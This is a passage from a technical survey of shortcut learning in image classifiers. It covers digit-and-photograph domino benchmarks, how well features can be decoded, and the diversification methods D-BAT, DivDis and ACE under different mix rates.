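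Training has three stages. The whole network first trains in the standard way. Next, only the last layer trains, with the penalty added. Finally, the last layer stays fixed while the rest of the network trains with the penalty. Fixing the last layer prevents the network from avoiding the penalty by discarding its complex features and leaving only simple ones to reconstruct.

The second stage raised accuracy on photographs from 51.9% to 59.1%. The next table shows the results after all three stages. The right-hand column shows the results after replacing the last layer with a new one trained on random digits.

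| Training | With its own last layer | With the new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| Three stages with the penalty | 68.1% | 77.4% |

The first column measures how well the network classifies photographs when the digit is neutral, and the second measures how well a linear classifier can do so from the network's features. Both improved, so the third stage changed the features and not just their weights. The penalty produced these improvements without any conflicting images in training. But the final classifier was still about 20 points below the 88.5% ceiling, and a linear classifier on its features was 11 points below.

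### Vehicle features that become faint during training

How much a decoder finds can also depend on the stage of training. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov study a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first its output is close to zero for every example, so the hidden units barely affect one another's training. Each unit turns towards a direction in the data that predicts the label, and its weights grow exponentially. The units in the most predictive directions grow fastest, and their weights soon become much larger than the others'. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the network's size.

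They also prove that if training continues indefinitely on a dataset with four clusters that no straight boundary can separate, the other units become negligible compared with those in the dominant directions. This part of the proof assumes that a network with only four units converges in a particular way, an assumption they support with experiments.

If the same thing happens in image networks, vehicle features should become harder to decode during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this with a single ResNet-18 on ten-class MNIST-CIFAR images, with the two halves completely correlated and the starting weights at 1/32 of their usual size. At intervals during 256 passes through the data, they trained a linear decoder on randomly paired test images to predict the photograph's class.

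Decoding accuracy for the photographs rose quickly at first and peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% with the same training procedure on plain CIFAR-10. The digit was about 99% decodable. Between passes 64 and 256, accuracy on the photographs fell by about eight percentage points. With the usual starting weights, it fell by about six points, and the drop varied more between runs.

The first decoder had a mild penalty on large weights. A second decoder, trained without the penalty, didn't lose accuracy, though its weights became about 50 times larger. The photograph information was still present but had become very small relative to the digit information, which makes it harder to call the change forgetting.

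For example, if a vehicle feature shrinks to a fiftieth of its former size, the decoder needs a weight 50 times larger to give it the same influence. The penalty depends on the square of the weight, so it becomes 2,500 times larger. A decoder with a penalty may therefore miss a feature that another decoder would find, so whether a feature counts as decodable depends partly on the decoder.

When 5% of the training images could have a mismatched digit, the decline disappeared. This fits the two-class results at 95% correlation, although the network still relied too much on digits. It also raises the possibility that Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-20, which trained for 500 passes, had more decodable vehicle features earlier in its fully correlated runs.

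The 45% peak is weak evidence that the network learned anything from the photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that accuracy may rise early because features learned for digits are more useful for photographs than random features are. Addepalli and colleagues used two separate networks and reached a decoded accuracy of 65.1%, which suggests that photographs can be decoded more accurately when they don't have to share a network with the digits. But the experiments differ in other ways too. Tsoy and Konstantinov used much smaller starting weights and trained their decoder on only 7,500 images.

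Decoding is a more useful measure for networks trained on partly correlated images. *The Rich and the Simple* reports it alongside ordinary worst-group accuracy for MNIST-CIFAR at 95% correlation, and treats it as the better indication of how much of the core feature the network has learned.

### Blocking the directions that read the digit

If standard training leaves vehicles mostly unlearned at complete correlation, the obstacle could be the network or the training process. Yunis (2026) tested this in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* by training a four-layer fully connected network on zeros and ones paired with cars and trucks.

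A singular value decomposition breaks each layer's weight matrix into input directions, ranked by how strongly the layer responds to them. Yunis assumes that the top directions represent the features the network relies on most. The method trains a series of networks and blocks each new one from using the top directions of earlier ones.

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. For every layer except the last, take the three highest-ranked input directions and add them to a list of blocked directions.
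3. Start a new network from random weights and train it without using any direction on the list.
4. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

If the columns of *V* are the blocked directions for a layer, and *G* is the gradient that would normally update its weights, training uses

*G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

instead, where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the update that lies along the blocked directions. Yunis removes the same part from the weights themselves.

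Two tests show which half each network uses. One replaces the digit with a digit from the other class and keeps the label, and the other does the same with the vehicle. In the early rounds, swapping the digit raised the error rate to almost 100%, and swapping the vehicle changed nothing. In the late rounds, swapping the vehicle produced an error rate above 70% according to the main text, or at least 60% according to a figure caption. Swapping the digit had much less effect than in the early rounds.

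A network that reads only the vehicle, and recognises 70% of vehicles, would misclassify 30% of ordinary images, 30% of those with a changed digit and 70% of those with a changed vehicle. The late networks' errors come close to this pattern. These networks had learned to use the vehicle from images in which it always agreed with the digit, without any unlabelled or conflicting images.

The networks turned to the vehicle only after the digit had become hard to use. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected the digit and carried little signal from the photograph. In the following rounds, the networks found finer and finer curves in the digit. Teney and colleagues had run into the same problem when they trained networks one after another and each found a different part of the digit. In this experiment, the rounds continued until little of the digit was left.

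The decoding results are less dramatic. Yunis combined the middle layers of five networks and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the vehicle, a task where guessing would score 50%.

| Networks | Vehicle's effect on the answer | Vehicle decoded from the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | almost none | 65.1% ± 0.5 |
| Late rounds | strong | 69.3% ± 3.9 |

Yunis takes the higher score as evidence that later networks extract more information about vehicles. This evidence is weak, because the increase of 4.2 points is only slightly larger than the spread among the late results. The change in how much the networks use that information is much clearer. The vehicle could be decoded from the early networks with 65.1% accuracy but had almost no effect on their answers.

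The early networks may not have learned about vehicles, despite the 65.1% score. Yunis warns that the decoder is almost as powerful as the original network, which probably inflates both scores. Even with random starting weights, a fully connected layer also passes on much of the information in the pixels. Together with the first-layer digit detectors, this suggests that the early networks carried vehicle information without having learned to extract it. The change in later rounds shows that the architecture could learn about vehicles, so the training process was the main obstacle.

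As with the collages and D-BAT, networks that rely on the digit do better on ordinary validation images. Training error was near zero in every round, but validation error rose as the networks came to rely on the harder half.

The method didn't work in larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes, then tested how well a linear classifier could use their features on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained with blocked directions reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two groups had similarly redundant features, probably because a network can satisfy the restriction by rearranging the same features among its units.

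## How often the halves conflict in the unlabelled images (2023 to 2025)

Yunis's networks came to rely on the vehicle without any unlabelled images, but D-BAT and DivDis need such images to separate a vehicle classifier from a digit classifier. Whoever builds the benchmark chooses the mix rate, which is the share of these images whose halves conflict. In the main domino experiments of Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues, the digits in the test-like unlabelled images were random, so the mix rate was 0.5. Real unlabelled data may have a different rate. In scans from a new hospital, for example, the metal token might contradict the diagnosis in 5% of cases or in 60%.

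Benoit and colleagues were the first to vary this number systematically on dominoes. They report its complement, the spurious ratio.

### What each loss charges for the right answer

Suppose one classifier reads every digit correctly, another reads every vehicle correctly, and both classes are equally common in both halves. This is the pair that a diversification method should find. At mix rate *m*, the two classifiers give different answers on a share *m* of the images. Their mutual information, in bits, is

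1 − *H*(*m*), where *H*(*m*) = −*m* log₂ *m* − (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *m*).

*H*(*m*), the binary entropy, is the uncertainty about the vehicle that remains once the digit is known. At *m* = 0.5 the digit reveals nothing, so a full bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is zero. At *m* = 0.1 only 0.47 bits remain, so the two answers share 0.53 bits. (One bit equals the 0.69 given earlier as the maximum for two classes, which used natural logarithms.)

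D-BAT's agreement loss is easier to work out. If both classifiers are 99% confident, each conflicting image costs 0.02 and each aligned image 3.92.

| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis), bits | Average agreement loss (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 3.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

DivDis therefore penalises the right pair at every mix rate except 0.5, and D-BAT penalises it whenever some images don't conflict. The 0.5 figure for DivDis depends on the class balance. If a share *a* of the digits are zeros and a share *b* of the vehicles are automobiles, the mutual information is zero at a mix rate of *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*, which is 0.32 with 80% zeros and 80% automobiles.

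A penalty on the right pair of classifiers does harm only if another pair has a lower penalty. For DivDis at high mix rates, such a pair is easy to construct. At *m* = 0.75, the second classifier can follow the vehicle on two thirds of the conflicting images and the digit on the rest. It then contradicts the first classifier on exactly half of all images, so their mutual information can be zero. It also fits the training set perfectly, but it would score only 83% on images with random digits.

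At low mix rates, the problem is instead that the penalty works against the classification loss. Of the four simple rules that fit the training set, the digit rule and the vehicle rule are still the pair with the lowest mutual information at *m* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.1. The classifiers can get below that value only by also disagreeing on aligned images, which look just like the training images. A network can either accept errors on the training images or memorise them and answer differently on new images of the same kind. The same conflict arises in D-BAT at every mix rate below 1.

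### A square with two boundaries

Benoit and colleagues first studied the problem using points in a square, as Pagliardini and colleagues had done to criticise mutual information. The correct label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half, and the shortcut is whether it is in the upper or lower half. The labelled points come only from the top left and bottom right, where both rules give the same answer. The rules conflict in the top right and bottom left.

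Every classifier is a straight line through the centre. The first is assumed to follow the shortcut, so its line is horizontal, while the correct line is vertical. To compare only the losses, Benoit and colleagues built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does.

Their Proposition 1 says that D-BAT finds the correct line when every unlabelled point conflicts, and that DivDis-Seq finds it when half of them do. Between those two mix rates, the line that DivDis-Seq finds makes an angle with the horizontal of

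90° − arctan((2*m* − 1)/*m*).

The angle is 45° at *m* = 1, about 56° at *m* = 0.75 and 90° at *m* = 0.5. Over the whole square, those lines classify 75%, 83% and 100% of the points correctly. The 83% figure matches the domino calculation above because both solutions contradict the first classifier on exactly half of the unlabelled data.

For D-BAT at *m* = 0.5, the proposition implies that the second classifier is the exact reverse of the first, so it gets every labelled point wrong. The proof assumes that both classifiers are completely certain, so the agreement loss is infinite if they agree on even one unlabelled point. But if the classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, a certain and wrong answer on a labelled point makes that loss infinite too, and the proof doesn't show which loss dominates.

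In experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points and a strong enough penalty, D-BAT's line turned gradually from the correct position towards the reversed one as the share of conflicting unlabelled points fell from 100% to 50%. Small networks that can draw curved boundaries behaved similarly. With these networks, D-BAT misclassified some labelled points when the share was 75% or 50%, while DivDis-Seq fitted the labelled points at every share tested but found the correct boundary only at 50%.

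### Drops of up to 30 points on dominoes

Benoit and colleagues then trained LeNets on digits joined to cars and trucks, and on digits joined to coats and dresses. The halves always agreed in the labelled images. The researchers varied only the pairing in the unlabelled images and always tested on images with random digits.

D-BAT did best when all the unlabelled images conflicted, and both versions of DivDis did best when half of them did. At other mix rates, a method's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. As the mix rate approached zero, the accuracy of all three methods fell to chance, because unlabelled images without conflicts add nothing to the training set. The scores were calculated as if someone always picked the better of the two trained classifiers, so the drops mean that neither classifier had learned the vehicle well.

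The two versions of the D-BAT paper fit this pattern for vehicles. The score was about ten points higher when the unlabelled images always conflicted than when their digits were random. For clothing, the two scores were almost the same, so the mix rate may matter less in this range when the hard half is easy enough to learn. The two versions may also differ in other ways.

The pattern stayed the same when Benoit and colleagues tuned *α*, the weight of the penalty. They tried several values and chose the best one separately for each mix rate, using labelled images with random digits. Larger values generally gave better accuracy, although Pagliardini and colleagues recommend a smaller *α* when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, because too much pressure to disagree can force the second network into errors.

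They also ran a version of the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as a shortcut that always matched it in training.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again does best at its predicted mix rate, but choosing the wrong method from the first two rows lowers accuracy by less than two points. The 30-point drops on dominoes are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a method would lose on other images.

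### Why more classifiers don't help

Benoit and colleagues found that training more than two classifiers on dominoes didn't make up for a badly matched mix rate, even though a larger collection has more chances to include the vehicle rule. They also tried two to five classifiers on bird photographs and pictures of household objects, and found no meaningful gain. On the birds, DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew towards 64. Preliminary checks suggested that averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to optimise. Results on the collages had improved with more classifiers, but the collages contain four features to find, and the method tested there penalised shared pixels instead of shared answers.

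A second proposition explains why numbers alone can't be enough. Take four test images with the correct labels 0, 0, 1, 1, and seven classifiers that give these answers:

- 0, 1, 0, 1
- 0, 1, 1, 0
- 0, 0, 0, 0
- 1, 0, 1, 0
- 1, 0, 0, 1
- 1, 1, 1, 1
- 1, 1, 0, 0

Any two of these classifiers agree on at most two images, which makes them diverse enough for either method, yet none gets more than two images right. The same construction, borrowed from error-correcting codes, gives 2,047 such classifiers for 1,024 test images. All of them can also fit the training set, because a flexible enough network can give any answers to images it wasn't trained on.

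D-BAT and DivDis do much better than this with two classifiers, so something besides disagreement must lead them to useful rules. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of rules that the network and its training tend to produce. A convolutional network is more likely to learn the vehicle rule as its second rule than an arbitrary list of answers.

### A mix rate depends on the first network's rule

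If the network's preferences matter that much, the same unlabelled images may suit one network and not another. Benoit and colleagues built a test to show this with plain CIFAR-10 photographs. The correct label divides the ten classes into two groups of five. They added two artificial labellings, one easy for a fully connected network (an MLP) to learn and the other easy for a ResNet-18.

The training set contains only photographs on which all three labellings agree, so each network has a shortcut that suits it. In one unlabelled set, the correct label always differs from the MLP's shortcut label and differs from the ResNet's half the time. In the other set, the two shortcuts are swapped. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy on new photographs selected in the same way as each unlabelled set.

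| Unlabelled photographs | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the MLP's shortcut | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict the ResNet's shortcut | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Someone comparing architectures would choose the MLP on the first set and the ResNet on the second. As the first set was gradually changed into the second, the accuracies moved roughly linearly between their values on the two sets. Benoit and colleagues did this only with D-BAT, because DivDis trains its classifiers together and so has no fixed first network to target.

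The result also means that an unlabelled set has a separate mix rate for each pair of rules. The one that matters to D-BAT compares the correct rule with whichever rule the first network learned. This is easy to overlook on dominoes, because almost every network learns the digit first. On the photographs, however, the same set had a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other.

### ACE: disagreement on a minimum share of images

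Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled data that has a suitable mix rate. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose a loss that needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. The company Aligned AI Limited partly funded their work, and a patent is pending, according to a footnote.

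ACE trains its classifiers to disagree on some of the unlabelled images and ignores the rest.

1. Train both classifiers to fit the labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image in a batch, multiply the first classifier's probability for class 0 by the second's probability for class 1.
3. Rank the images by this product and select the top *k*. If the batch has *N* images and at least a share *b* of them should be of this kind, *k* is *N* × *b*, rounded down.
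4. For each selected image, add −log *p*₁(0) − log *p*₂(1) to the loss. This treats the contradictory answers as if they were true labels. The other images add nothing.
5. Do the same with the two classes swapped.
6. Start with *b* at zero and raise it in equal steps, one after each pass through the data, until it reaches its full value.

An invented example with two unlabelled images shows the difference from D-BAT. The first classifier reads digits, and the second has begun to recognise vehicles.

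| Image | First classifier's probability of class 0 | Second classifier's probability of class 1 | Product | D-BAT's agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above a truck | 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0 above an automobile | 95% | 20% | 0.19 | 1.47 |

With *k* = 1, ACE selects the first image and does not use the automobile image. This adds a loss of 0.62, which makes the second classifier more confident that the first image shows a truck. D-BAT's loss is larger for the automobile image, on which the right pair of classifiers should agree.

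Daniels and colleagues compare the conditions under which the right pair of classifiers reaches the lowest possible loss in each method. With balanced classes, this happens at a mix rate of exactly 0.5 for DivDis and exactly 1 for D-BAT. For ACE, it happens whenever the frequency of each kind of conflict is at or above the bound.

When the bound is too high, ACE also penalises the right pair of classifiers. With a batch of 64 unlabelled images, the size used in the image experiments, and a bound of 50% split evenly between the two kinds of conflict, ACE selects 16 images of each kind. At a true mix rate of 25%, the batch contains only about eight of each, so about half of the selected images have matching halves. Each of those adds about 4.6 to the right pair's loss if both classifiers are 99% confident.

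A bound that is too low is safe but requires little of the second classifier. Suppose half the images conflict and the bound is 10%. A second classifier that followed the vehicle on a fifth of the conflicting images, and the digit on all others, would meet the requirement but score only 60% with random digits. After learning to recognise some trucks, the network may well recognise the rest, but this depends on its own tendencies because the loss doesn't require it.

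The proof assumes that all the unlabelled images are ranked at once, but training ranks one batch at a time, and the number of conflicts varies between batches. If the bound and the true mix rate are both 10%, ACE selects three images as conflicts of each kind in a batch of 64. About 37% of batches contain fewer than three of a given kind, so ACE selects some aligned images even though the bound holds on average. Setting the bound somewhat below the true rate reduces the problem.

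### How ACE did at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets in which the shortcut always matched the label in training:

- points on a plane, clustered in the four corners;
- digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing;
- digits with cars and trucks;
- Waterbirds;
- CelebA;
- Multi-NLI, pairs of sentences in which negation words are the shortcut.

The experiments used unlabelled mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with results averaged over three random starts. The comparison includes standard training, DivDis, D-BAT and two versions of ACE, with bounds of 10% and 50%. The main measure counts both rules that the classifiers should find, so to score well on dominoes a method needs a good digit classifier and a good vehicle classifier.

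In results pooled over the six datasets, ACE did better than the earlier methods when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT were sensitive to the mix rate, as expected from their losses. Gradually raising the bound made a large difference to the 50% version at low mix rates, where the full bound is wrong, but only a small difference to the 10% version.

Daniels and colleagues plot separate curves for the two domino datasets but give no accuracy figures, and they write that the individual results largely follow the pooled ones. This supports the ranking of the methods but provides no domino score to compare with the published ones for D-BAT and DivDis. Their clothing version also joins zeros to tops and ones to bottoms, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues used coats and dresses.

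ACE can set a separate minimum for each kind of conflict (0 with truck, 1 with automobile) or a single minimum for both together, and this choice clearly mattered on the dominoes. Separate minimums worked better on the dominoes and the points, where the two kinds are equally common, and a single minimum worked better on the other three datasets. In CelebA's unlabelled set at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind of conflict makes up 49% of the photographs and the other only 1%, so an even split would require far more of the rare kind than exist. A user therefore needs to know roughly how the conflicts divide between the two kinds, as well as how common they are overall.

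The dominoes also make a cleaner test of DivDis than the CelebA photographs. On balanced dominoes, the right pair always has zero mutual information at a mix rate of 0.5. On CelebA, changing the mix rate also changed the class balance, which moved that point. When the mix rate was 0.75, the point was also at 0.75, so DivDis did not penalise the right pair.

A separate experiment on Waterbirds does come with numbers. It used the ordinary version of the dataset, in which a few training images conflict.

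| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The two ACE rows differ only in the bound, which accounts for about 17 points in each of the last two columns. On birds, the 50% version leads DivDis by about as much as results vary between runs, but its second classifier learned the background much better. D-BAT improved to 89.6% on birds when its two classifiers were trained on separate labels for background and bird. Daniels and colleagues think this is because a first classifier that has learned the background more cleanly disagrees with the bird classifier more consistently.

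### Choosing a model and a bound without test labels

The earlier methods used labelled images from the test setting to choose between trained models. Daniels and colleagues instead add each model's loss on labelled validation images, whose halves agree, to the method's own loss on unlabelled images. They keep the model with the lowest total.

For ACE, this total loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it was a good guide to test accuracy only when the mix rate suited the method, as one would expect if the right answer is penalised at other mix rates. The labelled part alone was misleading for ACE, where a lower loss tended to go with worse test performance, and uninformative for DivDis. It worked for D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues used it to choose when to stop training D-BAT, but not to choose its settings.

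They use the same idea to find the bound. If the classifiers have learned the right pair, the validation loss should stay low while the bound is below the true mix rate. Once the bound passes that rate, ACE has to select aligned images and the loss should climb. So they can train with many bounds and take the highest one before the loss climbs.

The signal was very strong on both domino datasets and moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA. But the climb is gradual, so Daniels and colleagues had to choose a threshold. They set it at 20%, already knowing the true mix rates and test scores. They call the choice ad hoc and leave open whether it suits other datasets. The search also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate bound needs its own training run.

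### What a user still has to know

ACE requires less than the other two methods. Its user needs to know only that at least a tenth of the unlabelled images conflict, while DivDis needs conflicts to be exactly as common as they would be by chance, and D-BAT needs every image to conflict. All three still need some conflicts in the unlabelled images, and nobody can check for these without some idea of what the two rules are.

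Measuring the mix rate directly requires labels. On dominoes this is simple in principle, because the mix rate is the error rate of a perfect digit reader on test-like images. If the true rate were 10%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen labels would usually fall within about six points of it. But Lee and colleagues needed only one well-chosen label to pick the right head, and the ten or so conflicting images among the 100 would show which half determines the label. Measuring the mix rate this way therefore means collecting much of the information that these methods are meant to do without.

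A correct bound also doesn't determine which feature the classifiers disagree about. Daniels and colleagues call it a basic limitation that the classifiers can disagree based on an unrelated feature, as long as they still fit the labelled images. A domino has few other features they could use. But in scans from a new hospital, two classifiers could meet a 10% bound by disagreeing on every image with an unfamiliar contrast setting, and the loss would be as low as if one of them had learned to recognise pneumonia.

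## How the choice of images, network and optimiser changes the result

Besides the mix rate, domino experiments differ in their pictures, the positions of those pictures, the network and the optimiser (the rule that turns training errors into weight changes). The relative difficulty of the two halves has the clearest effect. There is less evidence on the effects of optimisers and weight decay. Most experiments keep the digit in one place, so they assume, without testing, that its position doesn't matter.

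### How much easier the digit is

Most domino papers assume that digits are easier than clothing and clothing is easier than vehicles. *Beyond Distribution Shift* measures difficulty with prediction depth, the layer from which a simple classifier applied to the network's internal features already gives the network's final answer. Easy images have a low prediction depth.

| Pictures | Average prediction depth |
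|---|---|
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch | 1.1 |
| MNIST digits | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 3.9 |
| Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) | 5.0 |
| SVHN house numbers | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.8 |

A digit above a photograph gives a gap of 4.6 layers, and clothing above a photograph a gap of 2.9. In the first row, a trivial clue, a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels, makes the characters easier to classify than MNIST digits. In the blanking tests described earlier, only shortcuts with a lower depth than the core feature did harm. A designer who used vehicles as the shortcut and digits as the core feature would therefore expect the shortcut to do almost no harm.

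The size of the gap is harder to study by changing the hard half. D-BAT did best with digits as the hard half, less well with clothing and worst with vehicles. But vehicles are harder to classify on their own, so some of that difference would remain without any shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues instead kept the vehicles and changed the easy half from digits 0 and 1 to digits 7 and 9, and then to dresses and coats. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pretrained networks performed better across shortcuts of differing difficulty. A linear classifier can often recognise the vehicle from a pretrained network's features before any further training, so these networks are of little use for studying how a network learns that feature.

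Qiu and colleagues could measure the delay more exactly on their parity data, where new examples never run out. Simpler shortcuts generally delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. They explain this with a short calculation, which they prove for an idealised network.

Suppose a network has learned only the shortcut, which is right in a share *p* of the training images. To minimise its loss, it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of *p*. Each image then pushes the rest of the network towards the core feature in proportion to the remaining error. That error is 1 − *p* on an aligned image and *p* on a conflicting one. Aligned images make up a share *p* of the data and conflicting ones 1 − *p*, so the average push is 2*p*(1 − *p*). With an uninformative shortcut it would be ½. The ratio of the two is

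4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.19 at a correlation of 95% and 0.04 at 99%. The difficulty of the shortcut doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines when the slowdown begins. A network learns an easy shortcut almost immediately, so it learns the core feature at the reduced rate for nearly the whole of training.

A large gap also makes some repair methods look better than they are. JTT and a similar method called Spare use a partly trained network to pick out the conflicting images. This works if the network learns the shortcut long before anything else. Qiu and colleagues built a domino set with a harder shortcut and core feature, and compared the images each method selected with the conflicting ones. The overlap (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5. Giving the selected images extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

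### When a less reliable feature wins

How reliably a feature predicts the label is separate from how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. On dominoes, the mix rate of the training images sets the digit's predictivity, while the choice of pictures mainly affects availability.

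The main dataset independently varies how prominent each feature is and how often it matches the label. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it at most that often. Each number is multiplied by an amplification factor and spread across the network's 100 inputs in a random direction, and the two results are added together. Raising the shortcut's factor makes the shortcut more prominent without making it match the label more often.

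The two features are correlated, so even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's. They call the difference shortcut bias, and it can range from −1 to 1.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the less reliable feature. Adding layers increased this bias towards the amplified feature. The bias was relatively small in networks with linear hidden units, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

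A theorem for very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the trade-off. If *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance from its class average to the boundary, measured in standard deviations, a network with standard rectified (ReLU) units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

*a* × *μ*.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. By this rule, the network prefers the less reliable feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The theorem depends on several approximations and predicts only which feature the network prefers, not how strongly. Hermann and colleagues used a ratio of 64 to study the effect of depth.

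They also tested size as a form of availability. Each image contained a circle and a square at random positions, and each shape's colour carried one of the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape. With a size ratio of four, it did so even when the larger shape was the less reliable clue. Standard dominoes don't test this effect because both halves have the same area. By this measure, a digit that filled most of a large photograph would be a stronger shortcut than a small digit in the corner.

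### Digits that only narrow down the answer

In the experiments so far, the digit alone could give a complete answer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) uses digits that only narrow the choice to two classes, so the network needs the photograph to choose between them. In the training images, the digit 1 appears with automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with dogs and trucks. The label is always the class of the photograph. The test images include all eight combinations of digit and photograph class.

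A ResNet-18 behaved like a decision tree. The digit narrowed the answer to two classes, and the network then output the one that looked more like the photograph. It labelled 99.73% of the test images with a 1 as automobile or cat, and within that group it labelled 99% of the dog photographs as cat. With a 2, it tended to label automobiles as trucks and cats as dogs.

The network's overall accuracy was 49.2%. Random guessing among four classes would give 25%, while a perfect tree of this kind would score 50%, getting every aligned image right and every conflicting one wrong. The network distinguished vehicles from animals in 96.8% of images, so it had learned something from the photographs.

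Du then retrained the last layer on data from the test distribution and compared the result with a network trained only on photographs.

| Network | Exact class | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| With a new last layer | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

Retraining closed about half of the gap in the first column. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost the missing information, but the network may also never have learned it. The digit already separated automobiles from trucks, so the network didn't need to learn that difference in training, though it did need to tell automobiles from cats. This explanation fits the high scores in the second column.

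Reversing the roles gave a different result. Du paired automobiles with the digits 1 and 2, and cats with 7 and 9, and took the label from the digit. The photograph could now have narrowed down the answer, but the network didn't use it and scored 99.2% on all combinations. The network therefore begins with the easier clue, even when the harder one could narrow the choice, and uses the harder one only if the easier one leaves the answer open.

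Du repeated both versions with white corner patches, which are even easier than digits. When the patch narrowed the label to a few classes and the digit determined which one, every prediction was a class the patch allowed. Given a patch that allowed only 1 or 2, the network labelled most 7s and 9s as 2, the more similar shape. With these roles reversed, accuracy was 100%. A dataset with all three clues produced a three-level tree, with the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers showed the same order.

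These results qualify the 2020 finding that networks ignore the vehicle completely. Networks do so when the digit alone determines the label.

### Where the digit sits

In Du's images, the digit is a fourth colour channel added to the photograph's red, green and blue. The two pictures therefore cover the same area, so the images are not strictly dominoes. This may make the digit even easier to isolate, since a first-layer filter with zero weights on the photograph's three channels responds only to the digit.

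Stacking the two pictures also makes the digit easy to isolate because the middle of the digit is always in the same place. The digits 0 and 1 are linearly separable only because of this. If the digit could appear anywhere in the image, the same pixel could be ink in one 0 and background in another, and the digit would no longer be a linear feature. This should matter most for fully connected networks, because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position and should detect a digit whose position varies more easily.

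Fixed positions also help the researcher, who can shuffle or blank one half without touching the other and can read a heat map easily. Shah, Pagliardini, Kirichenko and their colleagues all kept the digit in one place, so their experiments cannot show how much the result depends on its position being fixed. Hermann and colleagues placed circles and squares at random and showed that a shortcut can survive this, but a network can recognise a colour without knowing where it is.

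In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed the digit over the photograph as a black silhouette. Hidayat also reversed the roles, making the digit the core feature and the background the shortcut. Each of the ten digits had its own fixed set of *N* CIFAR-10 photographs, regardless of what they showed, so a network could find the label by memorising which photographs went with which digit. At test time, the same photographs appeared behind different digits.

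With one photograph per digit, a LeNet followed the background almost every time. It read the digit correctly in 37.5% of test images with four photographs per digit, 71.3% with eight, and over 91% with 32 or more. The digits were equally hard throughout, so a feature's difficulty depends on how much it varies as well as on what it depicts. Thousands of different cars and trucks are much harder to learn than a 0 and a 1, but eighty particular photographs can be easier to memorise than ten digits are to learn, so the photograph is not always the hard part of the image.

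Other choices changed the point at which networks switched from relying on the background to relying on the digit. With eight photographs per digit, two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%, compared with LeNet's 71.3%. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds. However, the larger of these two did better than the smaller, and the comparison leaves out training runs that failed to fit the original task. The loss function had an effect of similar size: switching LeNet from Hidayat's normal choice, squared error, to the more common cross-entropy lowered its accuracy by 33 points. With 64 photographs per digit, cross-entropy did slightly better.

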